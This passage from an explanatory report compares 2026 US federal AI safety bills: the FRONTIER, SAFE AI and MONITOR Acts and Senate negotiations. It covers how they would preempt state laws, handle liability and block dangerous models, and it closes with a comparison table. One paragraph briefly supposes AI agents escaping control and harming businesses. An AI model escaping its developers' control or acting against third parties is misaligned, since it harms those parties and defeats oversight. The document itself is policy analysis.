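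Ordinary injury suits would mostly have survived, because the bill preserved general laws that do not target AI developers. If the imaginary developer Alder skipped a promised test, the families in the pathogen case might no longer be able to use a violation of SB 53 to show negligence, but they could try to use a violation of the federal Act. They could not sue a licensed verification organization that had carelessly approved the model, because the bill gave these organizations immunity from claims over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct.

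Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and the audit rules in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. A blog post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, objected that the bill had dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. An employee could report an incident to the under secretary but might be fired for it. California's whistleblower rules might have survived preemption, since they fall outside the three areas, but New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

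The bill's timing was also a problem, because developers would have had at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, while the preemption clause seems to have had no such delay. If Congress had passed the bill in January 2027, California might have been unable to enforce SB 53's framework duties for a year before the federal ones began.

### How the proposals changed in the fall

In September, Senate negotiators discussed a bill that would override the state statutes and be stricter than them. The Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating with Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court.

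The senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was impossible to tell whether a breach of the duty would help an injured person sue. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but warned that regulation might take a while.

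In October, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework that also drew on the states' approach. The same month, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release even harder to prevent. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was among the critics Hashim cited.

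On November 19, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs described their proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling," according to her office. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released draft text on December 2, Targeted News Service reported. That week Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, put forward the MONITOR Act.

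*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three bills on December 4 and found that none would preempt stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a license before release.

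The SAFE AI Act goes furthest: government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release or internal use, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of the developer's research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. If third parties include companies, the bill would help businesses that lose money to escaped agents, which the AI LEAD Act would not.

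Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the secretary of commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. Because the bill is a floor, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would continue to apply until then, whereas a ceiling that took effect immediately would preempt them.

| Proposal | Main duties or powers | Who would enforce it | Effect on the state statutes | Ordinary injury suits |
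|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework (March) | No new AI regulator | Existing agencies | Would bar state rules on AI development | At risk when a third party misused the model |
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, whistleblower protection | CAISI; U.S. and state attorneys general | Would displace them for three years | Preserved |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Frameworks meeting federal minimums, incident reports, audits; emergency orders | Commerce Department; U.S. and state attorneys general | Would displace duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Mostly preserved, but licensed verifiers get immunity |
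| Senate talks (September) | Duty of care; power to block releases | Federal government, details undecided | Would override them | Unclear without a text |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (November) | Independent evaluations; power to block models | Commerce Department | Stronger state laws stay | No bar reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft (December) | Frameworks, incident reports, government testing, safety standards; power to block models | Commerce Department, including CAISI | Stronger state laws stay | No bar reported; adds liability to third parties |
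| MONITOR Act (December) | License before release | Commerce Department | Stronger state laws stay | No bar reported |

### The position before the new Congress

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three newest bills with sponsors from both parties. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte in early December, but he had not joined her revised bill. The White House was adopting part of the states' approach without a statute. Hashim and his colleagues reported that the White House's "SI Force" gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

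*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. The drafts that spare state laws should therefore have a better chance if their sponsors reintroduce them. But a bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and the framework he published in March called for the preemption that these drafts leave out.
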